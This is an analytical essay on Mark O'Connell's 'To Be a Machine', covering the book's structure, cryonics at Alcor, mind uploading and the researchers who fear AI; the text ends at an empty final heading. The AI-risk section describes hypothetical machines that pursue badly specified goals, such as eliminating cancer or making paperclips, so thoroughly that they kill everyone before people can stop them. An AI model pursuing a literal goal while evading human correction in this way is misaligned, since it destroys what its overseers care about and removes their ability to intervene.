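# Mark O'Connell's "To Be a Machine" (2017): structure, argument and central thesis

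## The book, its chapters and how it is told

*To Be a Machine* (2017) is first-person reportage by the Irish writer Mark O'Connell about transhumanism, the belief that people can and should use technology to escape the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. O'Connell visits people who freeze the dead, people who hope to copy minds into computers, people who put electronics under their own skin, and researchers who fear that artificial intelligence will kill everyone. He listens to them, argues a little, and returns home to his wife and small son in Dublin.

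Granta published the book in London and Doubleday published it in New York in 2017. The Granta edition has 241 pages. On 30 April 2018 the book beat five other finalists to win the Wellcome Book Prize, a £30,000 British award for books on health and medicine, according to the news report *Cyborg-lit* (2018). Edmund de Waal, the artist and writer who chaired the judges, said O'Connell had brought into focus questions about mortality and "what it might mean to be a machine", according to The Press and Journal's *Wellcome Book Prize winner tackles transhumanism*.

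O'Connell came to the subject as a literary critic who wrote about books for Slate and The Millions and had no training in science. *To Be a Machine* was not quite his first book. Rob Doyle, reviewing it for The Stinging Fly, lists an earlier scholarly study of the novelist John Banville and an ebook, *Epic Fail*, on bad art and viral fame. Even so, Doyle has the sense that O'Connell is only now making his debut. The Irish Times' *Mark O'Connell wins £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize for 'To Be a Machine'* also called the book his debut, and Publishers Weekly's advance review, *To Be a Machine* (2016), called him a debut author.

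### Where O'Connell starts

O'Connell was interested in transhumanism before he wrote the book. After college he wrote a short piece on it for Mongrel, a small Dublin magazine. In The Millions' *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he recalls what the New Yorker writer Steve Coll told him for that piece. Coll had been at a Silicon Valley party with people who had joined Google at the start and were enormously rich by their early thirties. They were wondering what to do next, and they all gave some version of wanting to stay alive long enough to spend the money.

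The idea took hold of him years later, when his son was born. The book's first line is "All stories begin in our endings: we invent them because we die", and O'Connell moves quickly from there through Gilgamesh, Achilles and the Garden of Eden to a maternity ward in Dublin. *What does it mean to be a machine?*, an extract from these opening pages, describes him holding the baby for the first time and thinking that there ought to be a better system. He then reads a newspaper at the bedside and finds it full of massacres and rapes. Some time in those first months, his wife tells him that if she had known how much she was going to love the child, "I'm not sure I would have had him." She means that a person might not knowingly take on love for someone so easily hurt.

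O'Connell then notes that "condition" in the phrase "the human condition" can mean either the way things are or an illness to be treated. Transhumanists hear it in the second sense. He borrows a description of them from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote after the launch of the first satellite about a future man in "rebellion against human existence as it has been given". He says early on that he is not a transhumanist, but he admits to a basic sympathy with the movement's premise, "that human existence, as it has been given, is a suboptimal system".

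That concession is smaller than it looks, because one can agree that ageing and death are terrible, as most religions do, without seeing them as faults in a mechanism that a good enough engineer could fix. Believing they can be fixed in this way is what makes someone a transhumanist, and O'Connell found that belief stated most boldly in a letter.

Max More, an Oxford-educated philosopher and a central figure in the movement, wrote *A Letter to Mother Nature* in August 1999, read it aloud at a conference in Berkeley, and reposted it on his blog ten years later (More, 2009). Writing on behalf of nature's "ambitious human offspring", he thanks her for her work so far, complains that much of it is shoddy, and announces seven amendments to the human constitution. People will stop tolerating ageing and death, and each will decide how long to live. They will extend their senses and add new ones.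 They will enlarge their memory and intelligence. They will supplement the outer layer of the brain with a "metabrain", a network of sensors and processors that increases their self-awareness and lets them adjust their emotions. They will take control of their genes and choose their own bodily form. They will cautiously reshape their motives and emotional responses in ways each person judges healthy. Finally, they will build technology into themselves rather than remain purely biological.

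O'Connell thought More's letter was the clearest statement of transhumanist principles he had come across, though it had "a whiff of madness" about it. His summary is fair but selective. He includes the amendments about death, the senses, the brain, the genes and the move beyond biology, but omits the one about motives, in which More hopes that people will let go of their need for dogmatic certainty. This amendment is the closest to ordinary moral self-improvement, so readers who know the letter only through O'Connell will think More cares more about upgrading bodies and brains, and less about character, than he does.

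O'Connell concluded from the letter and further reading that the movement rests on a mechanistic view of people, in which they are devices with a duty to become better ones. He wanted to know how someone might become a cyborg or exist as code, and whether artificial intelligence was more likely to redeem the species or annihilate it. These questions all depended on the one in his title, what it means to be a machine "or to think of yourself as such". The second half of that question matters most. In an interview for Penguin Random House's *Mark O'Connell*, he says that transhumanism is perfectly logical for anyone who already thinks of himself as a machine, since he would naturally want to be a better one. If so, the main dispute is over whether people are machines, and questions about the technologies come after it. O'Connell warns readers in the first chapter that he ended up more confused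 than before about what a human being is.

### The chapters and their order

The titles below come from the blogger James Wallace Harris (2017), who annotated the book chapter by chapter in *To Be A Machine by Mark O'Connell*.

- "System Crash": the birth of the son, More's letter and the questions O'Connell sets himself.
- "An Encounter": O'Connell meets Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who describes the future he hopes for.
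- "A Visitation": a trip to Alcor, the company near Phoenix, Arizona, that More runs and that stores bodies and heads at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them.
- "Once Out of Nature": mind uploading, under a title from Yeats's poem "Sailing to Byzantium".
- "A Short Note on the Singularity": the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people and machines will merge.
- "Talkin' AI Existential Risk Blues": the researchers who think artificial intelligence could end humanity.
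- "A Short Note on the First Robots": an interlude on where the idea of the robot came from.
- "Mere Machines": a robotics contest staged by the Pentagon's research agency, at which many of the robots fall over.
- "Biology and Its Discontents": a group near Pittsburgh who implant devices in themselves.
- "Faith": a conference on transhumanism and religion in California.
- "Please Solve Death": scientists and investors who want to cure ageing, under a title from a sign that one transhumanist held up outside Google.
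- "The Wanderlodge of Eternal Life": a road trip in a bus shaped like a coffin with Zoltan Istvan, who ran for president of the United States on a promise to defeat death.

The epigraph comes from Don DeLillo's novel *White Noise*, which O'Connell was reading while he wrote. Plevin quotes the epigraph's best-known sentence, "Technology is lust removed from nature", in *Being Machines*. Just before that sentence in the novel, the same speaker says that technology gives people an appetite for immortality and also threatens to wipe them all out. The passage gives O'Connell a reason to include a long chapter on human extinction in a book about living forever. DeLillo's speaker treats the hope and the threat as two sides of one thing, and so do many of the people O'Connell met. He said in The Ringer's *Mark O'Connell's Journey Among the Immortalists* that most of those who think AI may well destroy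 everyone also think that, if it doesn't, they will be uploaded and all will be splendid. The short note on the Singularity fittingly sits between the material on mind uploading and the material on AI risk.

The book does not follow the order in which O'Connell did the reporting. The strangest scene in "Faith" is a service held by Terasem, a small transhumanist religion, in a veterans' hall in Piedmont, California. It took place at nine in the evening, after a long and mostly boring conference, when O'Connell was thinking of leaving. He told The Ringer that this was the first reporting he did for the book and his first experience of actual transhumanists. The scene appears late in the book, after the material on the scientists.

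Delaying the Terasem service helps the scientists, because a reader who began with it would find it hard to give the brain researchers a patient hearing. O'Connell's own reporting did begin there, which may be part of why he hears religion in nearly everything his subjects tell him. "Beneath the talk of future technologies, I could hear the murmur of ancient ideas", he writes, in a line Doyle quotes in The Stinging Fly. A reader who takes the chapters in order sees the parallel with religion build up slowly, as if from the evidence, although O'Connell had seen it on the first night.

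### The narrator and his method

Nicole Clark writes in the Los Angeles Review of Books that in a typical chapter O'Connell tells an anecdote, profiles a person, and then points out a similarity between that person's thinking and his own. She also notes that he describes events both as he experienced them and as he saw them months later. At the robotics contest, for example, he laughs with the crowd when the machines topple over, then later, at his desk, wonders what he was laughing at.

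O'Connell intersperses his trips with scenes at home. In one, his son panics after learning that people die and that he will too. His mother calms him by saying that men are working on the problem, that his father's book is about this, and that maybe nobody will have to die any more when he's big. Doyle remarks that a secular couple are reaching for the sort of comfort they had supposedly given up along with the Church. It is the best of the domestic scenes because it puts O'Connell in no better position than the people he writes about. Elsewhere he stays out of the narrative for long stretches. Doyle had hoped for something stranger in form and felt a "mild, creeping disappointment" over the first fifty pages, but then came to enjoy the book as what he calls straight journalistic non-fiction.

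O'Connell worried for a while that he was the wrong person to write the book. He told The Millions that he could sense when a claim was mad but lacked the knowledge to refute it, and that he came to hope his ignorance was "a feature of the book rather than a bug". It clearly helped to get people talking. Dillon (2017), in *To Be a Machine*, a review that shares the book's title, thinks O'Connell's relative innocence about technical matters drew intimacies as well as arguments from his subjects. It also meant that the book offers little independent judgement on whether transhumanists' aims are achievable. O'Connell also left out the consequences of achieving them, such as overpopulation or the problem of how to fill an endless life, because those questions interested him less.

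The narrator's nationality also matters. O'Connell told The Millions he felt he was writing about America as much as anything else. When his American publisher proposed American actors for the audiobook, he refused because he thought readers needed to hear an Irishman being baffled. He was wary of the obvious joke about a European who goes to California and finds everyone crazy, and he points out that many leading transhumanists are Europeans or Russians who ended up in Silicon Valley. Max More was once Max O'Connor, and dropped the surname because he felt it connoted backwardness. Dillon notes that O'Connell does not mention the resemblance to his own surname.

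The reasoning baffled him most. Nothing he heard was completely illogical, he said in the same interview, "and yet the end result was always completely insane." He calls this kind of reasoning "magical rationalism". He thought there might be something Irish in it, and tried several times, without success, to get Samuel Beckett and Flann O'Brien into the book. The term describes very well how it feels to spend an afternoon with these people, but it doesn't rebut them. If every step holds and the conclusion still seems mad, either a premise is false or the conclusion is less mad than it sounds, and a critic has to say which. O'Connell's most likely candidate for the false premise is the picture of a person as a machine, which he attacks mainly by describing what it leaves out.

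O'Connell did not get to interview some of the people with the most money and influence. Peter Thiel, the investor whose funding he kept coming across, did not reply to him. Neither did Martine Rothblatt, the biotechnology executive whose writings inspired Terasem. Kurzweil "wasn't into talking", and O'Connell had no success with Calico, Google's company for research on ageing. He told The Ringer that he had always preferred the less prominent people, and the book is livelier for it. But he has also said, in a statement printed in Contemporary Irish Writing's *To Be a Machine*, that he was recording a moment when Silicon Valley's wealth and cultural power had made solving death seem a natural next project. On that subject, his sources are mostly people who want the money or have received some of it, and he has little direct contact with those who provide it.

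### Disagreement over the portraits

Reviewers mostly liked the book, and their complaints are about the people in it and the structure of the chapters. Beckman, in *The Great Hard Drive in the Sky*, wonders whether too many chapters follow one formula. O'Connell goes to a conference, questions a man with odd beliefs, has a small epiphany about being human, questions him again, decides that the man really is weird, and takes comfort in his baby son. The summary is funny and not unfair. The pattern is a problem because it settles each argument in advance, always ending with the child. Beckman still thinks that O'Connell portrays his subjects vividly and fairly.

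Clark disagrees that the portrayal is fair. In the Los Angeles Review of Books she writes that the subjects "read like caricatures" who exist to drive the plot, and that O'Connell portrays every transhumanist as an extremist. She thinks this is dangerous because readers who find these people merely silly will not notice when they propose something harmful. Her example is Istvan, who suggested spending money on robotic exoskeletons instead of on making the streets of Los Angeles accessible to wheelchairs.

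Olga Rachello found the opposite in *Lives of the Immortalists* (The New Atlantis). She thinks the book's strength is that O'Connell ties each person's wish to escape the body to something that happened to that person. Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist designer married to Max More, had an ectopic pregnancy in her early thirties and faced the possibility of dying. Tim Cannon, the leading figure among the Pittsburgh implanters, was an alcoholic who attempted suicide. Laura Deming, who started a fund for longevity research, realised as a child that her grandmother could no longer play with her and that nobody considered this an illness. Istvan nearly stepped on a half-buried land mine in Vietnam.

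Rachello is more convincing here. Those are particular lives, and it is hard to call a man a caricature once one knows why he came to distrust his own body. Clark's reading is also careless in places. She attributes to Istvan a vow to save himself for sex robots that his young travelling companion, Roen Horn, had made. Her mistake could also suggest that the portraits are not very distinct, since a professional reader confused two men on the same bus. Neither man objected to his portrayal. O'Connell told The Ringer that Istvan was delighted with the extract in the New York Times Magazine and that Horn thought it good promotion, though neither is a demanding judge, since both were on that bus to get attention.

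A life story explains why Cannon or Deming might come to hate the body's weakness, and it makes a reader like them, but it doesn't show whether they are right. It can even be a polite way of avoiding that question, because a belief traced to a childhood grief no longer seems to need an answer. O'Connell also does this to himself, tracing his own views back to a maternity ward.

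## Cryonics and mind uploading: can a person be separated from the body?

The Alcor Life Extension Foundation is in a business park near Phoenix, Arizona, next to Big D Floor Covering Supplies. O'Connell said in The Irish Times' *Who wants to live forever?* that there was "a real air of lassitude about the place" and that nobody seemed to be doing much work. Max More, who wrote the letter to Mother Nature, ran Alcor and showed him round. The Millions quotes More calling cryonics, the storing of the dead for later revival, "really just an extension of emergency medicine". In his view, Alcor preserves patients whom today's doctors have given up on so that better doctors can treat them later.

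### What Alcor sells

Song and Dever describe the procedure in *Brain Freeze*, drawing on Aurelia Song's career developing preservation methods. An Alcor member wears a bracelet with instructions for whoever is present at the death to cool the body, inject a blood thinner, keep up chest compressions and call Alcor. Alcor's team connects the body to a heart bypass machine, cools it nearly to freezing and replaces the blood with a clear solution so that clots don't block the vessels. The team then pumps in a mixture that includes antifreeze. Ordinary ice would tear the connections between cells, but water with enough antifreeze sets like glass, without forming crystals, in a process called vitrification. More told O'Connell that it makes "a kind of resinous block that just holds everything in place", according to The New Atlantis. Finally, the body goes into a steel flask of liquid nitrogen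 at minus 196 degrees Celsius.

Cold slows decay because chemical reactions run at about half the speed for every ten degrees of cooling. Song and Dever estimate that liquid nitrogen halves the rate 22 times. That slows reactions by a factor of about four million, so a second's worth of decay takes 48 days.

O'Connell reports a price of $200,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for a head, the more popular choice. Most people pay by making Alcor the beneficiary of a life-insurance policy. Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* shows that in 2022, $60,000 of the $200,000 paid for the procedure, $25,000 went into a fund for standby teams and $115,000 went into a trust for long-term care. Alcor's staff call a severed head a "cephalon", a zoologist's word for the head section of certain animals, many of them extinct. O'Connell thought they made heavy use of the euphemism.

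In O'Connell's account, Alcor's sales pitch is that it can't guarantee resurrection but "you're seriously diminishing your chances if you don't" sign up. This is hard to fault as far as it goes. Burial offers no chance of revival, so any chance is an improvement, provided that the client would be glad to wake up and the $200,000 has no better use, such as supporting a family.

The pitch also assumes there is some chance of revival, and sometimes there may be none. In the 1980s Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf of Alcor stopped the hearts of cats and varied the delay before starting the bypass machine. A thirty-minute delay extensively damaged the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Human clients often wait much longer, because they die alone at night or their relatives forget to call or don't want to. Song, who joined Alcor as a client before working in the field, concludes that doing something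 is not always better than doing nothing, since nobody could revive a brain that has lost its fine structure, even in theory.

No one has yet revived a person, or any complex animal, after the full procedure. In *Technoimmortalization*, Tallis, a philosopher and gerontologist, expects that clients would not survive the thaw even if the freezing did them no lethal harm. Other doctors are less certain. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports a survey of 334 American physicians from October 2025. Their median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information in the brain for a future revival, though 47 per cent found revival itself implausible. The first figure overstates the prospects for cryonics, because few deaths happen under ideal conditions and the information might survive without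 anyone ever learning how to use it.

Alcor has grown richer since O'Connell's visit. Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*, whose writer is an Alcor member, reports that 2025 was one of its best fundraising years, helped by a very large gift from Martine Rothblatt's family. The article also says that Alcor has since carried out its first on-site whole-body CT scan, to check how far the antifreeze had spread. In the same update, Alcor's researchers report that about 40 per cent of the pig kidneys they preserve vitrify very well, while the rest form small ice crystals in the part that is hardest to reach. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses* (2026) reports that Alcor was storing more than 100 bodies, head down, by August 2026.

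### From the frozen head to the copied mind

More cryonics clients choose to preserve only the head than the whole body, partly because many don't want the old body back. O'Connell gathered that they would prefer to have their minds uploaded and put into a new body. He had heard about uploading from Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher whose "nice scenario" for the human future ends in whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's structure and activity into a computer so that the mind runs there. Sandberg expects uploaded minds to become far more powerful and to understand far more of the universe.

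In San Francisco, O'Connell met Randal Koene, who founded an organisation called Carboncopies to bring about emulation. In *‘Your animal life is over. Machine life has begun.’*, O'Connell (2017) breaks the process into three steps, warning that he is grossly oversimplifying. First, somebody scans a brain to record its neurons, their connections and the activity that passes along them. The scan then serves as a blueprint for reconstructing the brain's networks as a computational model. Finally, the model runs on some other material, perhaps a supercomputer or a humanoid machine.

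The theory behind the last step is substrate independence, the claim that a mind could run on any suitable material. Koene compares it to music, which stays the same whether it is on a CD or in an MP3 file. O'Connell asked him many times what it would be like to exist outside a human body, and Koene always answered that it would be like no single thing, because there would be no single body. O'Connell also quotes an article in the 1990s magazine Extropy that promised readers they could be a lion, a tree or "the coat of paint on a ceiling".

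Koene's MP3 example doesn't quite suit his argument. An MP3 is smaller than a CD track because it discards sound that listeners don't notice, and engineers could design the format only because they knew which sounds those were. Nobody has equivalent knowledge about brains. Tallis points out that writers on uploading don't agree on whether the scanner should capture the brain's activity or its microscopic structure, and that living tissue also contains chemistry that no wiring diagram records.

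Speed is part of the attraction of mind uploading. *Thinking Machines* (Dublin Review of Books, 2017) quotes a passage in which O'Connell notes that neurons fire about 200 times a second, whereas transistors operate billions of times a second. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and computer signals at up to the speed of light. By these figures, a computer's parts are millions of times faster than a brain's. An uploaded person wouldn't necessarily think millions of times faster, because a neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires, and a computer might need a vast number of operations to imitate that one event.

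Nobody can yet take even the first step with a whole human brain. Preservation is well ahead of scanning. In 2015 Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy published a method that fixes the brain chemically before vitrifying it, and it won two prizes for keeping the synapses of a rabbit's and a pig's brain intact. Song believes such a brain still holds all the information that makes someone who they are, but in a form no existing technology can extract. To look at preserved synapses, researchers cut tissue into slices at most 90 nanometres thick, which divides the body of a single nerve cell into about a thousand layers.

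A complete map might not be enough either. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses. A project called OpenWorm set out in 2011 to simulate the worm, but nobody had managed to do so from this map when Cogburn wrote *The Simulation That Failed*. Cogburn takes this as evidence against the whole idea of mind uploading. An optimist can reply that the map shows which cells connect but not how strongly, and that a better scan would fill the gap. Still, if a worm is this hard to simulate, Koene is far from emulating a human brain.

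### Is "software" only a metaphor?

O'Connell objects to the idea itself and has little to say about engineering obstacles of this kind. One of his objections is historical. "Brain Metaphor and Brain Theory", a paper by the computer scientist John Daugman, argues that people have always explained themselves through their most advanced machines. O'Connell summarises the argument in a passage reprinted in Mockingbird's *The New Gnosticism of the Transhumanists*. The Greeks and Romans took their language of humours from the pumps and fountains of antiquity. People in the Renaissance saw human life as clockwork. After the steam engine, Freud described pressures building up in the unconscious. Now people describe the mind as code running on the nervous system, and O'Connell thinks transhumanists have mistaken this latest figure of speech for a discovery, which he calls a "category error".

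The history is a good reason for suspicion, but being wrong about clockwork doesn't make people wrong about computation. O'Connell partly admitted this when he told The Millions that, since all thinking about ourselves is metaphorical, the computer is "as good as any" image we have.

Unlike a clock, a computer can imitate any process that someone can describe exactly enough, whether or not that process is itself a computer. Forecasters simulate storms without believing that the sky is a computer, and Koene could drop the metaphor and keep the project. His difficulty would then be that a simulated storm gets nobody wet, although a simulated calculation is a real calculation. Whether uploading works depends on whether minds are like calculations or storms in this respect, and Daugman's history of metaphors does not help decide which.

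Tallis attacks the word "information" instead. We can learn a tree's age from its rings, he writes, but the tree doesn't know how old it is. Events become information only when they inform somebody, so he concludes that information depends on consciousness and nobody can build consciousness out of it. This argument is strong against the claim, common among uploaders, that a person simply *is* information. It is weaker against the claim that a person is a pattern of causes and effects in the brain, since such patterns exist whether or not anyone reads them.

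### The paradox of the materialist ghost

O'Connell's other objection is philosophical. He writes that the idea of uploading starts from "an absolute materialism", the view that the mind arises from interactions between physical things, yet leads to the conviction that "mind and matter are separate, or separable". The Dublin Review of Books calls this the central contradiction of transhumanist thought.

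Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, can resolve the contradiction. Two people can break off a game of chess, set up the same position on a different board and carry on, or finish by post. The game needs a board, paper or memory to hold the position, and any of them will do. If minds are like that, one can believe that a mind could be moved out of a brain without believing that it could exist without matter. O'Connell's phrase "separate, or separable" combines these two claims, and only the second conflicts with materialism.

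O'Connell's objection still holds in one respect, because functionalism is an assumption that materialism doesn't require. A materialist can just as consistently believe that consciousness depends on the chemistry of living cells, as digestion depends on the chemistry of the gut, and would then expect an uploaded brain to behave like a person but feel nothing. Koene needs this view to be false, and materialism alone doesn't rule it out. O'Connell would have done better to press him on this point than to accuse him of inconsistency.

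Reviewing the book for the New Statesman in *Dear Google, please solve death*, the philosopher John Gray (2017) grants that uploaders have a reply to the charge of bad materialism, but argues that uploaded minds would still depend on matter. Cyberspace consists of computers and networks, and if these broke down, every mind stored in them would be lost. The machines in turn depend on companies, courts and power supplies. In the 1980s Gray met some cryonics enthusiasts in California who told him that revival was not much more than a century away. When he asked them to consider the wars and financial crashes of the previous hundred years and say why their refrigerators would survive another century like it, they looked at him blankly.

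Cryonics has already had failures of this sort. The Cryonics Society of California, which preserved the first human being in 1967, relied on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration. When they stopped, the society folded and all its clients thawed except the first. Alcor learned from this and takes payment in advance, keeping part of it in trust. It argues that a project that may last centuries needs "centuries-long financial planning". A trust is a sensible protection against relatives who stop paying, but it can't outlast the legal system that enforces it. Gray's argument is a sound objection to immortality, but not to uploading. A mind with backups on three continents would still be mortal, though much harder to kill than a person with one body.

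### Would the copy be you?

Backups raise a worse problem. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that if a prince and a cobbler swapped minds, memories included, the man in the cobbler's body would be the prince. Dublin Review of Books applies this to uploading and concludes that a machine with all of a client's memories would be the client. But Locke's prince still exists only once, whereas an upload is a copy, and Tallis observes that nothing would prevent technicians from making hundreds. Each would remember the same childhood and have an equal claim to be the client. They would immediately start having different experiences, so they could hardly all be one person. If the scan left the original alive, he could meet his immortal copy but would still die himself.

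Gray wonders whether revived bodies, too, would be mere clones of people who had died for good. That seems less of a worry, because if future doctors repaired and restarted a client's own brain, it would be the same organ after a long interruption. The worry is more serious for clients whose heads are being kept for scanning. They could decide that a successor who remembers being them is good enough, but $80,000 is a lot to pay for one when Alcor advertises a chance of survival.

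O'Connell's own answer is instinctive. He writes that he had a strong feeling that there was no distinction between "me" and his body. When The Irish Times asked whether he would like to be uploaded, he said he would rather be dead, and that he couldn't quite justify this intellectually.

The Dublin theatre company Dead Centre adapted the book with O'Connell as *To Be a Machine (Version 1.0)*, starring Jack Gleeson. It streamed live from an arts centre on 1 October 2020, during the pandemic, as a "live-audience-upload-experience". Dead Centre's virtual reality sequel, *To Be a Machine (Version 2.0)*, opened in Dublin in September 2023.

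### Kurzweil, Terasem and the old religions

Koene's project is modest beside Ray Kurzweil's. *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious* (McCray, 2017) recounts how the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge suggested in 1983 that accelerating technology would bring history to "a kind of singularity" beyond which nobody could see. Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045 and expects it to turn out well, with the merged intelligence of people and machines spreading until it has turned the universe into a vast computer. He also hopes to bring back his dead father. One of his methods is to rebuild a personality from photographs, biographical details and other records. Even a functionalist should reject this method, because such records don't preserve the workings of a brain.

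O'Connell told the interviewer Henderson, in *The best books on Transhumanism*, that he reads Kurzweil as "essentially a work of religious mysticism". He had seen something closer to worship at the Terasem service in Piedmont, where the organiser, Jason Xu, could gather a congregation only by offering free pizza, according to Beckman. The makeshift room reminded O'Connell of neither the Catholic Church nor the Church of Ireland, the two churches through which he knew religion. He told The Ringer that the language was obvious nonsense, "almost like a parody of religion in a way that was completely sincere", and he doubted that even the man holding the service knew what was going on. Most transhumanists want nothing to do with such things, and any link with religion is almost taboo among them.

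O'Connell develops the comparison with Gnosticism, an early Christian heresy, further than any other. Gnostics believed that a lesser, evil god had made the material world and that human beings were divine spirits trapped in flesh. Transhumanists sound similar when they talk about escaping from meat. Unlike the Gnostics, though, those who hope to upload their minds want to move into better matter rather than leave matter behind.

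O'Connell told Henderson that he doesn't consider transhumanism a religion, since it has no god, no formal worship and no set dogma. He doesn't think it's a cult either, because nobody is in charge. But he thinks it is useful, "maybe necessary", to look at it alongside religion, and the book presents it as a new expression of the same ancient yearnings.

In her Los Angeles Review of Books review, *To Be a Machine by Mark O'Connell*, Nicole Clark objects to how heavily O'Connell presses the parallel between transhumanism and religion. She says the two have little in common beyond a promise of immortality, and suspects that the parallel was an excuse for him to wander through scripture and the Western canon. She is right that he overworks it. It also proves less than he sometimes implies, because an old wish can come true, as the wish to fly did after thousands of years.

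Clark suggests a better parallel, that transhumanists and religious believers both put their faith in something unproven. This fits Kurzweil, who is sure enough to name the year. It fits Alcor's clients less well, because a person can think cryonics will almost certainly fail and still sign the insurance form.

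## The researchers who fear artificial intelligence

O'Connell never warmed to the Singularity, but he took readily to the idea that artificial intelligence might kill everyone. He explains in *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?*, the version of this chapter that Slate published in February 2017, that he is a pessimist, and that human ingenuity seemed to him more likely to destroy people than redeem them. He couldn't quite believe the warnings, but he was fascinated that they came from people who had made fortunes out of technology. Elon Musk had spoken of "summoning the demon", and Peter Thiel had complained that people thought far too much about climate change and far too little about AI.

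Several institutes were by then studying existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. One of them, the Future of Life Institute in Boston, had the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman among its scientific advisers. O'Connell went to Berkeley to find out exactly what the researchers feared.

### What Soares and Russell told him

Nate Soares, who was in his mid-twenties, had left a well-paid job at Google the year before and had just become executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He met O'Connell in an almost empty office, wearing odd socks, no shoes and a T-shirt that read "NATE THE GREAT". A copy of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people, lay on the desk.

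They talked first about the benefits. A superintelligent machine would take over all scientific and technological progress, and might settle in days questions that had occupied scientists for centuries. Soares tapped his forehead and said that for now the only way to run a human being was "on this quantity of meat". He especially looked forward to running himself on something other than a brain.

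He didn't expect to get that far. "I do think that this is the shit that's going to kill me," he told O'Connell, and he thought it would kill everyone else too. He compared people trying to foresee what such a machine would do with chimpanzees trying to foresee what people will do. Companies were spending billions of dollars on building AI, he said, while fewer than ten people in the world worked full-time on making it safe, four of them in that building. This part of his case depends least on his pessimism, because even someone who thinks the danger is slight might want more than ten people to look into it.

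Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is harder to dismiss as an eccentric. He co-wrote the textbook most university students use to learn AI. Almost as soon as O'Connell sat down, Russell had him read a 1960 passage by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener warned that if people start a machine too fast for them to interfere with, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

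Russell told O'Connell that he often used the myth of King Midas. Midas wanted to be able to turn things into gold when he chose, but he asked for, as O'Connell puts it, the inability to avoid it, and so lost his food, his drink and his child. Russell insisted that the danger lay in people failing to say clearly what they wanted, not in machines going rogue.

### The cancer machine

The researchers argue that a machine pursues the goal people give it, and that people leave out most of what they care about because it seems too obvious to mention. This hardly matters with a weak machine, because someone can switch it off when it does something silly. A stronger machine can, without any malice, find ways to reach the goal that nobody had thought of, including ways that destroy the things nobody mentioned. If it is also much faster and cleverer than the people watching it, they may notice too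 late to stop it.

O'Connell asks readers to imagine telling a machine of vast scientific ability to eliminate cancer once and for all. The machine quickly concludes that the most effective method is to wipe out every species in which abnormal cells might divide uncontrollably. Before anyone can correct the mistake, it has killed every sentient creature on Earth, and it has no reason to think it has failed. Killing everyone fits the words "once and for all" better than a cure would, because a cure would leave behind bodies that could still fall ill.

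In Bostrom's more famous version, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole planet into paperclips and paperclip factories, killing people to use the material in their bodies. The goal is trivial this time, and it has no end point because the AI could always make one more paperclip.

These examples show that a machine could kill everyone without being wicked, conscious or faulty, just by being very good at a badly chosen task. Readers easily miss this. Gray, who summarises the worry quite sympathetically, describes the machine as slipping free from its programming, but the cancer machine is dangerous because it follows its programming. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Nicole Clark says the cancer story illustrates how little transhumanists think about the future, which is an odd conclusion because some transhumanists were using the story to warn about the future.

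But the examples don't show that anyone will build such a machine. They depend on the assumptions that it would pursue a single goal to the exclusion of everything else, that it could get the means to kill billions of people, and that no smaller disaster would come first and make its builders careful. The last assumption matters most, because engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures.

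A machine clever enough to exterminate every mammal would probably know that nobody wanted it to, but it might do so anyway. A tax lawyer also knows what a law was meant to do, and still looks for the loophole because that is the job. Whether the machine would behave like the lawyer depends on what it is trying to achieve, which is simply assumed in the cancer story.

### O'Connell in two minds

O'Connell describes two moods rather than taking up these questions. At times the idea struck him as a heroic fantasy of "cloistered egomaniacal geeks" who liked to think that the fate of the species lay in their hands. At other times he was convinced that he was the deluded one, and that thousands of the world's cleverest people were spending their days building something that would kill everybody. The idea then seemed to him "intuitively, poetically, mythologically right", which judges it as a story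 and leaves open whether it is true.

Soares had said that without people like those at MIRI "the default path is surely doom", and the phrase "default path" stayed with O'Connell all morning. He later learned that programmers use it for the list of folders an operating system searches for a program. From this he draws a view of reality as a system of commands, and concludes that this was exactly the apocalypse a programmer would imagine. The close reading is lovely, but Soares very probably meant only what will happen if nobody acts.

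The researchers complained to O'Connell about sensational newspaper coverage. He found this somewhat ironic, since their claims were already "about as sensational as it was possible for any claim to be". He was right about the scale of the claims, but the newspapers still misrepresented them. They tended to illustrate the story with the red-eyed killer robot from the Terminator films, although Russell was telling everyone not to worry about robots that hate people.

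O'Connell told The Ringer that AI was a particularly strong example of the rational talk and crazy conclusions he kept encountering, and that he probably should have taken a crash course in coding or formal logic first. Talking to a sceptical computer scientist would have helped him more, but Piero Scaruffi, a writer on AI and a self-described sceptic, notes that O'Connell didn't interview any sceptics. The book therefore presents the argument through its supporters, and the doubts come from O'Connell himself, who says he can't assess it.

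O'Connell instead explains why these people believe it. He told Gaffney (2017), in *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk*, that in their view the future is "either heaven or hell" and technology decides which, so only programmers can save the world. He saw this as an extension of Silicon Valley's usual boasting about what an app can do. Other writers have since taken the same approach. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, reviews Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* and compares today's believers in AI with the alchemists who promised Renaissance kings gold and eternal youth.

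This is a good reason to be careful with their testimony. When Soares says that doom is very likely, he is giving a personal estimate, and he belongs to a small group whose importance depends on his being right. But anyone can check the steps of the argument about badly specified goals without trusting the person who presents them. That argument also predates the subculture, since Wiener set out the core of it in 1960.

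### Fearing the machine and hoping for it

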